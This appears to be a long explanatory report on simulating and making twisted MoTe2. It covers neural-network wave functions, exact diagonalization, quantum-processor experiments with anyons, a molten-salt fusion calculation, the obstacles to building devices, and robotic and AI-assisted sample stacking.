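The network takes the positions of all the electrons or holes and returns a complex number, the value of the wave function Ψ for that arrangement. In *Solving fractional electron states in twisted MoTe2 with deep neural network*, Luo, Zaklama and Fu (2025) also give the network each hole's layer, because holes in twisted MoTe2 can tunnel between layers.

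The wave function Ψ must change sign when two identical holes trade places. A determinant, a number calculated from a square table, ensures this. The table has one column for each hole and one row for each orbital, and swapping two columns reverses the determinant's sign. In the textbook version, each entry depends on the position of only one hole, so the holes hardly respond to one another. In a neural wave function, a network learns to calculate each entry from the positions of all the holes.

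The Laughlin state shows how much this adds. Suppose the entry for orbital k and electron i is

zᵢᵏ × ∏ (zᵢ − zⱼ),

where k runs from 0 to N − 1 and the product covers all the other electrons j. The determinant is then exactly Laughlin's polynomial, apart from a possible minus sign. The powers of z produce each difference zᵢ − zⱼ once, and the extra factors supply it twice more. For 34 electrons, a full list of occupied orbitals could have 6 × 10²⁶ entries, while this table has 34 rows and 34 columns. A state can therefore be highly entangled and still be simple enough for a network to learn.

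Training repeats three steps:

1. The program draws several thousand arrangements at random, with probabilities proportional to |Ψ|². To do this, it moves the holes slightly, many times over, and accepts or rejects each move according to how much |Ψ|² changes.
2. For each arrangement R, it calculates HΨ(R)/Ψ(R), where H is the system's energy formula. The average of these values is an estimate of the state's energy.
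3. It adjusts the network's parameters to lower that average.

No state has less energy than the true ground state, so the lower of two calculated energies is the better estimate, even when nobody knows the exact answer. Luo and colleagues drew 4,128 arrangements per round and trained for 1,000 rounds on all but the smallest systems.

The time per round grows as N⁴ for N holes. Calculating the determinant takes about N³ operations, and the program may need to do this about N times to reach a fresh arrangement. Doubling the number of holes multiplies the time by 16, whereas the work for exact diagonalization grows exponentially.

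### Results for twisted MoTe2

In real materials, exact diagonalization can also include only a few moiré bands, because each extra band adds a huge number of possible patterns. In twisted MoTe2, the repulsion between holes can exceed the gaps between bands, which mixes the bands. A neural wave function works with the holes' positions, so it doesn't have to leave any bands out.

Luo and colleagues tested this on six holes in nine moiré cells at a twist of 3.0 degrees. The network's energy was lower than the five-band exact diagonalization result and about 6 meV per hole lower than the one-band result. The 6 meV figure applies to a dielectric constant of 5. Most models use 10 to 20, which makes the repulsion at most half as strong, so the advantage should be smaller under realistic conditions.

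In *Deep Learning Sheds Light on Integer and Fractional Topological Insulators*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a different network and got lower energies than three-band exact diagonalization. Most of their calculations took a few hours on eight graphics processors.

| Study | Filling | Twist | Moiré cells | Holes | State found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luo and colleagues | −2/3 | 2.6° | 36 | 24 | Fractional |
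| Luo and colleagues | −4/7 | 2.6° | 49 | 28 | Fractional |
| Luo and colleagues | −1/3 | 2.6° | 36 | 12 | Charge density wave |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | −2/3 | 2.0° | 12 | 8 | Fractional |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | −1/3 | 2.0° | 48 | 16 | Charge density wave |

Even with one band, 28 holes in 49 cells can be arranged in about 8 × 10¹¹ ways for each total momentum, far too many for exact diagonalization.

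The smaller −2/3 calculation provides the stronger evidence of a fractional state. Li, Chen and colleagues found three lowest-energy states with nearly equal energies, then simulated threading magnetic flux through the system. The three states turned into one another and returned to their starting order after three flux quanta, as expected for a state with charges in thirds. Luo and colleagues relied on less direct tests, which states without topological order could also pass. They found no sign of a regular crystal, and the long-distance fluctuations in density were at least as large as the state's Chern number requires. At −2/3 this measure was 0.667, at the theoretical minimum, and at −4/7 it was 0.636, above the minimum of 0.571.

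At −1/3, one-band exact diagonalization had predicted a fractional state near 2 degrees. When Li, Chen and colleagues included more bands, they instead found a charge density wave, and the signal of its regular pattern grew in proportion to the system's size. Their result agreed with experiments at the time. Researchers have since reported a fractional state at −1/3 for twists between 2.6 and 3 degrees, so the charge density wave that Luo and colleagues found at 2.6 degrees may not match the real material.

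The method also works at whole-number fillings. At one hole per cell, Li, Chen and colleagues found that the holes gather in one layer below about 1.75 degrees. From about 2 degrees they form a magnetic state with a Chern number of one, and above about 4 degrees neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. At two holes per cell and about 2 degrees, they found a topological insulator in which the two valleys have opposite Chern numbers. This result is consistent with an experiment.

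Neural networks are well ahead of quantum computers at finding the ground states of twisted MoTe2. They have approximated the ground state of 28 holes in a model fitted to the material, whereas the largest round Laughlin state on a quantum processor has six electrons with an artificial repulsion between them. But the method doesn't measure how far a neural wave function is from the true ground state, and if two phases have nearly the same energy, training can settle on the wrong one.

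The networks have also been used mainly for ground states. Li, Chen and colleagues list excited states, changes over time and the effects of temperature as future work. Simulating changes over time is probably the best opportunity for quantum computers. A network must find an accurate new wave function at every moment as the entanglement grows, while a quantum computer can apply more gates to the state it already holds. Moving anyons around each other is a problem of this kind.

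### Where calculations still disagree with experiment

*Large scale theoretical investigation of the phase diagram of twisted bilayer MoTe2* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) compared exact diagonalization with experiments for twist angles from 2.13 to 4 degrees. The calculations included either one or two bands per valley. Adding the second band corrected two false predictions of the one-band model: a fractional state at −1/3 over much of the angle range and a magnetic state at −4/3. The table compares the two-band results with experiments.

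| Filling | Calculation with two bands | Experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2/3 | Fractional at nearly all twists | Fractional, 2.5–4° |
| −3/5 | Fractional, 2.45–4° | Fractional, 2.6–4° |
| −4/7, near 3.7° | Fractional | Fractional |
| −3/7, near 3.7° | Not fractional | Not fractional |
| −2/5 | Fractional, 2.65–3.7° | Fractional, 2.6–3° only |
| −1/3 | Charge density wave near 3.7°, uncertain at smaller twists | Charge density wave at 3–4° in one study, fractional at 3.5° in another and at 2.6–3° |
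| −1/2 | No clear composite Fermi liquid | Signs of a composite Fermi liquid |

In a composite Fermi liquid, each hole binds magnetic flux, and the resulting particles behave like those in an ordinary metal.

Li, Yu and colleagues chose the strength of the repulsion partly because it gave the observed state at −2/3 filling, so the agreement there is not an independent test.

A more powerful computer would not resolve every disagreement. At −1/3, the state calculated for angles between about 2.65 and 3.5 degrees depends on which set of atomic orbitals the researchers used in the underlying DFT calculation. If a quantum computer were given the same bands, its results would have the same uncertainty.

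The case for a better solver is strongest at a filling of −1/2. The one-band model has a clear composite Fermi liquid, but adding the second band brings other states down to similar energies. The calculations covered only 16 and 20 moiré cells, so calculations on larger systems with more bands might show which state has the lowest energy.

Another open question is whether a non-Abelian state forms at a filling of −3/2. Earlier calculations predicted one at a twist angle of about 2 degrees, but Li, Yu and colleagues found no sign of it at 2.13 degrees. They suggest the results may differ because the earlier work first adjusted the bands for the average repulsion between holes. The disagreement also matters for the 2+2 stack, whose flat second band interests researchers partly because they hope to find non-Abelian states there.

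Exact diagonalization is close to its limit here. At a filling of −2/3, a system of 21 cells and two bands has 2.5 billion patterns even if all the holes are in one valley. Li, Yu and colleagues reduced this to 130 million by allowing at most four holes in the second band.

A half-filled system of 36 cells, with two bands and all the holes in one valley, would have about 10¹⁵ patterns for each momentum. It would need 72 qubits, fewer than several existing processors have. The circuit would be harder to run, because the energy formula would have about 92,000 separate terms for the ways two holes can scatter while conserving momentum, compared with 59 in the Washington circuit. A better choice of orbitals would reduce that number, but probably not enough for current machines. Expósito and colleagues propose ideal quantum Hall states as a controlled starting point for developing methods for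 these more realistic systems. Neural networks may be used on such systems before quantum computers are, because Luo and colleagues already plan to study fillings of 1/2 and 3/2.

### Using AI to guide quantum simulations

Cao proposes a partnership in two directions. In one, researchers would "use AI to guide quantum simulations". For the Laughlin circuit, a model could predict the gate angles from the number of electrons, the circumference of the cylinder and the strength of the repulsion.

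The present circuit has only five angles, and an ordinary optimizer finds them, so there is little need for AI to help choose them. A 100-qubit version might need six passes through the layers, and therefore about 30 angles, and no ordinary computer could simulate it to tune them. A model trained on many small circuits could then suggest starting values, but the large circuit would lie outside its training data. Researchers could check the suggestion by measuring the energy on the quantum computer, although noise would blur the result.

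AI could also help correct errors. A model would train on noisy measurements from circuits whose exact results are known, learn how noise changes those results, and estimate the noiseless result of a new circuit. This works only if the new circuit has similar errors, which is hardest to check for large circuits.

Wu and colleagues list "machine-learning-assisted protocols" among the methods that researchers have already developed for preparing fractional quantum Hall states.

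### Using quantum computers to train AI

Quantum computers would in turn produce data that improve AI models. A model trained on measured energies, densities or correlations for many systems would predict the same properties for new ones. Current force fields inherit the errors of DFT, and more accurate training data could remove some of them, especially in materials with strongly interacting electrons.

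Speed is one obstacle. IonQ's Forte takes about a third of a second per run, so the 5,000 runs used to measure one density profile would take half an hour. Huang and colleagues trained their improved force field on 710 DFT calculations. Measuring 710 density profiles would take two weeks, and 710 entropy measurements, at six hours each, would take about six months.

The data also have to be better than ordinary computers can provide, which rules out systems as small as the six-electron Laughlin state. Random noise partly averages out over a large training set, but a model will learn any error that is consistently in the same direction.

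Data from a quantum computer could also help train neural wave functions. Each reading of the qubits gives one pattern of occupied orbitals, drawn with probability |Ψ|², as does the random sampling in step 1 of the training. A network that works with orbitals could first learn to match the measured patterns and then lower its energy on an ordinary computer. The second stage would also have to find the signs of the wave function, which the readings don't contain, but it could correct some of the quantum computer's errors.

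### A fusion project that combined the tools

*Quantum Computations on Fusion Blanket Molten Salts* (Das, Pinheiro Dos Santos and colleagues, 2026) combines machine learning, supercomputers and a quantum computer to study FLiBe, a molten salt of fluorine, lithium and beryllium that could surround the plasma in a fusion reactor. Neutrons from the plasma would turn some of the lithium into tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that the reactor needs as fuel. A one-gigawatt reactor would use about half a kilogram of tritium a day, and the world has only about 25 kilograms. Operators would therefore have to recover tritium from the salt, and how easily they could do so depends on how strongly the salt holds it.

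The three tools had separate jobs:

| Tool | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| Machine-learning force field | Simulated the moving atoms of the molten salt |
| Supercomputers and university clusters | Ran the DFT and reference calculations, split the problem into fragments and calculated the final energies |
| IBM quantum processor | Suggested which electron patterns matter in the larger fragments |

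The researchers trained the force field during the simulation, much as DPmoire does. They cut clusters of 21 to 23 atoms from the simulated salt and split each cluster into one fragment per atom, with extra orbitals to represent the atom's surroundings.

The quantum processor handled fragments with at least 13 orbitals, the largest of which needed 66 qubits. It prepared an approximate state and measured, up to a million times, which orbitals were occupied. An ordinary computer then repaired faulty occupation patterns, selected the important ones and found the combination with the lowest energy. Noise does less damage here than in the Laughlin experiment because the quantum computer only supplies candidate patterns, and the ordinary computer calculates the energy.

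For nine clusters without tritium, the energy differences were within 0.7 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) of an exact solution of the same fragments. Splitting the clusters into fragments caused much larger errors. The results differed from calculations on whole clusters by about 12 kcal/mol on average, and by about 110 kcal/mol for the tritium binding energy.

At 900 kelvin, the thermal energy is about 1.8 kcal/mol. Das and colleagues calculate that an error of 0.7 kcal/mol would change an equilibrium constant by a factor of less than 1.5. The same formula gives a factor of nearly 800 for an error of 12 kcal/mol. The method therefore can't yet predict how tritium behaves in the salt.

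The project did not demonstrate quantum advantage either. Ordinary computers solved the same fragments of the tritium-free clusters exactly, and standard chemistry methods handled whole clusters. The nine tritium-free clusters also lacked the strong correlations that make those methods fail. When IBM (2026) announced the work in July, its executive Jerry Chow described this kind of computing as "now a practical scientific tool". The calculations show that the processor can be a useful part of a larger program, but they do not show that it was necessary.

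The project is a limited example of one direction of Cao's partnership. Machine learning supplied the atomic arrangements for the quantum calculations, but it did not design the circuits, whose starting parameters came from a standard chemistry method. The quantum results have not yet contributed to AI models, though Das and colleagues call them "a natural source of training and validation data" for future ones. Those models would need many more results, since an earlier study of a different salt averaged over 400 arrangements to correct a single DFT prediction.

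### The self-improving design loop

The "self-improving design loop" in the university's announcement goes further than a partnership. It would need at least six steps:

| Step | Progress so far |
| --- | --- |
| AI proposes a promising material | Partial: force fields predict the structures of stacks that people choose |
| Ordinary computers calculate its bands | Demonstrated, with errors of a few meV |
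| A quantum computer predicts how its electrons behave together | Demonstrated for small, known models, but not for a new material |
| A laboratory makes and tests it | Demonstrated by people for twisted MoTe2, without a quantum computer's help |
| Engineers build better qubits from it | Not demonstrated for twisted MoTe2 |
| The improved computer finds the next material | Not demonstrated |

The Washington quantum-computer study belongs to the third step. The hope behind the loop is older than the study, because when the University of Washington described the discovery of fractional states in twisted MoTe2, it already suggested that such states would speed up quantum computing.

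Making samples could limit the loop's speed even if the computing steps worked. At the University of Chicago, Shuolong Yang and Yuxin Chen are developing an AI robot to grow iron selenide superconductors one atom-thick layer at a time. Yang says even the best researchers can make only one or two of these films a day. The team has built a robot that deposits thin layers of silver, but is still developing the version for quantum materials. That version would not transfer directly to twisted MoTe2, because researchers make those samples by peeling and stacking sheets.

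Turning an exotic material into a qubit is even harder. Microsoft is trying to do so with Majorana particles, which Palmer (2025) calls "as-yet theoretical" in *Quantum Computing Gamble Bets on Stealthy Majorana Qubits*.

Quantum computers may also be able to use anyons without a new material. Harvard University's *Universal Gates from Braiding and Fusing Anyons on Quantum Hardware* (2026) describes an experiment on 54 qubits of Quantinuum's H2 processor. The researchers prepared a state with non-Abelian anyons, then braided and fused the anyons to perform a set of gates sufficient for any quantum computation. They did not actively correct errors. Researcher Ruben Verresen calls the work "a proof of principle" in the University of Chicago's *Braided, exotic particles could build reliable, universal quantum computers*.

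## The distance from simulation to working devices

The University of Washington announcement lists energy-efficient electronics and components for quantum computers as eventual uses for quantum materials. Nobody has yet built either from the thick stacks that Fan and colleagues simulated. The best guide to the difficulties is the twisted MoTe2 bilayer, which several laboratories have measured since 2023.

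### How edge currents and weak fields could save energy

In an ordinary wire, electrons bounce off impurities and vibrating atoms, and these collisions turn some of their energy into heat. The interior of a Chern insulator has an energy gap, so current flows only along the edges, and all the electrons on one edge travel in the same direction. An electron that meets an impurity has no backward-moving state to scatter into, so it continues past, and the edge has no resistance along its length.

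The circuit as a whole still has resistance, because current enters and leaves the edge through metal contacts. The total is h/(Ce²), which is about 25,800 ohms for a Chern number of 1 and 38,700 ohms for the −2/3 state. A copper wire 20 nanometres wide and 40 high has roughly 60 ohms per micrometre, so it would have to be about 0.4 millimetres long to reach 25,800 ohms. *Imaging moiré flat bands and Wigner molecular crystals in twisted bilayer MoTe2* (2024) reports clean areas only micrometres across. Over such short distances, copper would waste less energy than this circuit.

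Weak-field switching could save energy because the energy needed to charge a transistor's gate grows as the square of the voltage. *Integer and fractional Chern insulators in twisted bilayer MoTe2* (2023) showed that electric fields can move a MoTe2 bilayer between topological and ordinary states. For the 2+2 stack, Fan and colleagues predict a sharp change in polarization at 2 mV/nm. With 5 nanometres of insulator on each side, producing that field would take less than 0.1 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts in a modern processor. A gate with the same capacitance would need roughly a hundredth of the energy.

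However, this field changes a hole's energy by only 1.4 meV from one layer to the next. The thermal energy at room temperature is about 26 meV, which is enough to spread the holes over all the layers regardless of the field. The switch could work only well below 16 kelvin, the temperature at which the thermal energy is 1.4 meV.

### The conditions twisted MoTe2 needs

In the first electrical measurements, the fractional states had the right Hall resistance but also a few thousand ohms of resistance along the sample. In *Observation of High-Temperature Dissipationless Fractional Chern Insulator*, Park, Li and colleagues (2025) eliminated this resistance for the −2/3 state in a bilayer twisted by 3.7 degrees. The "high temperature" in the title means below about 2.5 kelvin. The team grew crystals with about a hundredth as many defects as commercial ones, and used the tip of an atomic force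 microscope to push trapped contamination out of the measured area. The −3/5 state still had a resistance of about 3,000 ohms along the sample.

Better samples may raise the working temperature, but probably not by much. Park and colleagues estimate that the −2/3 state has an energy gap equivalent to about 20 kelvin. The state also needs the holes to magnetize, and *Twist-angle-dependent quantum phase diagrams in twisted bilayer MoTe2* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for magnetism at 10 to 15 kelvin in bilayers twisted by 3.5 to 4 degrees. Even an ideal refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin uses about 120 joules to remove one joule of heat at 2.5 kelvin. Energy savings would therefore be easiest in equipment already kept cold for another reason.

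The currents were also tiny. Park and colleagues used 0.2 to 0.5 nanoamperes, and Sun and colleagues stayed below 3 nanoamperes to avoid heating the sample and disturbing its fragile states. A transistor in a processor carries thousands of times more current. The researchers chose these currents cautiously and did not measure the most the materials could tolerate, but a practical device would have to tolerate much larger currents.

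Sun and colleagues measured fifteen bilayers with twists from 3.79 to 5.76 degrees. The fractional states disappeared within a few tenths of a degree:

| Twist | Fractional states | Integer Hall state at one hole per cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.79° | −2/3, −3/5 and −4/7 | Yes |
| 4.08° | −2/3 only, with an inexact Hall resistance | Yes |
| 4.14° | None | Yes |
| 4.55–4.69° | None | Only in an electric field |
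| About 5° and above | None | None |

Above about 5.6 degrees they found superconductivity instead, at temperatures up to about 0.2 kelvin.

A device also needs the same twist everywhere. *Universal Magnetic Phases in Twisted Bilayer MoTe2* (2025) describes a sample whose local twist ranged from 2.2 to 2.8 degrees. The number of moiré cells per unit area grows as the square of the angle, so a voltage that puts two thirds of a hole in each cell at 2.8 degrees puts 1.08 holes in each cell at 2.2 degrees. Different parts of one sample can therefore be in different phases. In Park and colleagues' device, the −2/3 state covered a density range of about 5 per cent, equivalent to a twist variation of only 0.09 degrees.

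Strain causes similar problems. The 2024 microscopy study found strains of up to 2 per cent. If only one layer stretches by that much, a moiré pattern at a twist of 3.7 degrees distorts by about 30 per cent, because a small twist magnifies any mismatch between the layers. But the fractional states can survive some disorder. *Direct magnetic imaging of fractional Chern insulators in twisted MoTe2* (2024) identifies uneven moiré cells as a main source of disorder, yet reports signs of four fractional states at 1.6 kelvin.

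Making electrical contact is also difficult, because a barrier tends to form where a metal meets a semiconductor. Park and colleagues added small platinum gates that pull extra holes into the contact regions. Sun and colleagues instead used flakes of tantalum diselenide, a metallic layered crystal. Platinum contacts can also strain the MoTe2, and *Universal Magnetic Phases in Twisted Bilayer MoTe2* attributes the uneven twist in its sample to this strain.

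### Why Laughlin anyons are not enough for a quantum computer

A topological quantum computer would store information in a liquid with anyons and process it by moving the anyons around one another, which is called braiding. The result depends on which anyons go around which, not on their exact paths, so small errors in the motion don't affect it.

In the one-third Laughlin state, moving one anyon in a full loop around another multiplies the whole wave function by a phase of 120 degrees. If the anyons sit at fixed positions in a simple flat sheet, the liquid has only one lowest-energy state, so it has no set of states in which to store a qubit. The overall phase does not affect any measurement result.

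The liquid's three lowest-energy states on a doughnut-shaped surface could store information. Carrying an anyon around one of the doughnut's two loops changes the relative phases of these states, and carrying it around the other cycles the states. Combining these moves gives only nine distinct operations, whereas a universal computer must be able to approximate every possible operation. The system could therefore serve as a memory, but it would need other kinds of gates to compute.

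With non-Abelian anyons, even a flat sheet has several states of equal energy for the braids to act on, and the order of the braids matters. Braiding one type, called Fibonacci anyons, is enough to perform any quantum computation, but these anyons are hard to produce. With simpler types, researchers must also use fusion, in which they bring two anyons together and measure what remains.

### A universal set of gates on 54 qubits

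Researchers at Harvard University, the quantum-computer company Quantinuum and two other universities published their 54-qubit experiment in *Nature* in July 2026. It combined braiding and fusion of anyons to get a universal set of gates, as Carlos Mochon had proposed in 2003. The anyons follow the rules of S₃, the group of rotations and reflections that leave an equilateral triangle unchanged.

The team used a three-by-three grid with opposite edges joined, as on a doughnut. Each of the grid's 18 links has six possible states and takes three qubits to represent, so the whole grid takes 54 qubits. Each anyon that stores information is labeled with one of the triangle's three reflections. Two anyons with matching labels form a qutrit, a unit of information with three states (0, 1 and 2).

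Moving one anyon from a first pair around a second pair performs the gate

|a, b⟩ → |a, −a − b⟩,

where the arithmetic is modulo 3. If a is in an equal superposition of 0, 1 and 2 and b is 0, the gate entangles the two pairs. But braiding can only shuffle the labels. Fusion adds measurements that can, for example, rule out the label 2 and leave a superposition of 0 and 1. The team used this to prepare a magic state, a special state that standard error-correcting codes need for universal computing and that usually takes many extra qubits to produce.

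| Test | Measured | Ideal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between pairs after the entangling braid | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 1 |
| Fusion leaves no charge, neutral input | 0.84 ± 0.04 | 1 |
| Fusion leaves no charge, charged input | 0.06 ± 0.03 | 0 |
| Comparison leaves no charge, matching labels | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 1 |
| Comparison leaves no charge, different labels | 0.32 ± 0.04 | 0.25 |

These results clearly show the expected behaviour, but the errors are far too large for a long calculation. The fidelity of the starting state was between 0.970 and 0.988 per link, or between about 0.58 and 0.80 for all 18 links, after the team discarded about 24 per cent of runs. The researchers tested the operations separately and did not correct errors. They also could not test the main appeal of anyons, that information becomes safer as the anyons move farther apart, because two anyons on this grid are never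 more than one step apart in either direction.

Researchers can prepare larger S₃ states without adding steps if they measure some qubits partway through the circuit and adjust later gates based on the results. Unlike the fixed-length circuits for thin-cylinder states, this method also works on wide surfaces.

### What a processor can show about a material

Anyons on a processor obey the intended rules because researchers choose gates that create the right entangled state. Researchers can therefore use a processor to test how to braid and fuse anyons, even when no suitable material exists. These tests do not show that a particular solid contains such anyons.

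The two systems also protect information differently. In a solid, creating an anyon takes energy. With an energy gap Δ equivalent to 20 kelvin, the factor exp(−Δ/2kT) at 10 millikelvin is exp(−1000), so heat would practically never create a stray anyon, although defects could still trap some. The ions in a processor have no such gap, so a faulty gate can create anyons without any added energy, and researchers have to detect and correct the errors. A processor experiment therefore cannot show how well a material would protect information, or how to move an anyon through a crystal with impurities and uneven strain.

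The same applies to the Laughlin state that Shen and colleagues prepared. The evidence for fractional states in twisted MoTe2 comes from measurements on the material itself. Those measurements have not yet included braiding, which *Integer and fractional Chern insulators in twisted bilayer MoTe2* named as a goal in 2023. More recently, Cao and Xiao co-wrote a paper on signatures of fractional charges in the material, listed in QuantumX's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026). Detecting a fractional charge is easier than moving one around another in a controlled way. The well-established fractional states in MoTe2, such as −2/3 and −3/5, are also expected to have Abelian anyons, so even perfect control over them would not provide a universal set of gates.

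### Making twisted stacks by hand and by robot

Researchers still make most twisted stacks by hand. They peel flakes from a crystal with adhesive tape, press them onto a silicon chip and search through hundreds under a microscope. They cut one flake in half so that both pieces start with the same orientation. With a soft polymer stamp, they pick up a sheet of boron nitride, which lifts the first piece by van der Waals attraction. They then turn the stage to set the twist, which was 3.7 degrees in Park and colleagues' case, and lift the second piece.

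Building the stack on the stamp keeps polymer residue away from the inner surfaces (Davari, Duong and colleagues, 2026, *Advances and opportunities for automated robotic preparation of 2D materials*). MoTe2 degrades in air, so researchers handle it in a sealed glovebox. Bubbles, wrinkles and tears are common, and in some studies of flat-band materials fewer than one sample in twenty succeeds.

Fan and colleagues' thick stacks may be easier to assemble than their thickness suggests. A ten-layer stack with one twist needs only two pieces, which can come from a single five-layer flake. A 2+2 stack made from a two-layer flake needs an extra 60-degree turn to give the right kind of interface. By contrast, the alternating trilayer that Beach and colleagues studied needs three pieces and two accurate twists.

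Robots can already build much taller stacks. Davari and colleagues describe a robot that assembled 29 alternating sheets of graphene and boron nitride, with a person confirming each placement. Another robot stacked up to 80 sheets in a vacuum, at up to 30 an hour, but it used uniform pieces cut from films grown across whole wafers. The best twisted MoTe2 devices use peeled flakes, which vary in shape.

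*An AI-driven robotic system for two-dimensional hetero-assemblies* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that stacks peeled flakes. It recognizes their outlines, plans the stack and tracks the edge of the stamp's contact area as it spreads. Using data from about 70 stacks, a reinforcement-learning program learned to adjust the stamp's height and temperature together, which kept that edge moving at a steadier speed. The robot made 100 twisted graphene stacks in about 200 hours. About 52 per cent were within 0.1 degrees of the intended twist, and the team found superconductivity in a device made from one of them.

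That accuracy would be enough to target a chosen part of the MoTe2 phase diagram. However, Li and colleagues measured the angles from optical images of the flakes, which do not show how much the twist varies inside a stack. The 52 per cent figure also cannot be compared with the one-in-twenty yield of manual work, because a stack can have the right angle and still fail as a device.

In *Qumus*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave a language model control of a small robotic laboratory at Princeton University. When asked for a graphene transistor, the system peeled and found a boron nitride flake, chose a layout and assembled the device in about 90 minutes. People had supplied the chip with its metal contacts, and graphene flakes were already in stock. The system does not yet work inside a glovebox, which it would need for MoTe2.

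A larger project, AURORA, aims to let researchers across the United States operate such robots remotely. The National Science Foundation is funding it with $20 million over four years, according to the University of Arkansas' *Robots and AI Could Speed Search for Quantum Materials* (2026). The project is only starting, but Khoa Luu, who leads its AI team, expects work that once took months to take "hours or minutes".

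A robot would help test the Washington predictions mainly by making a series of similar samples. It could make 2+2 stacks at angles between 2.2 and 3 degrees, in small steps, and researchers could look for the angle at which the bands change order. They would still have to grow the crystals, which took a month for Park and colleagues' device, add contacts to each sample, and cool it to a few kelvin.
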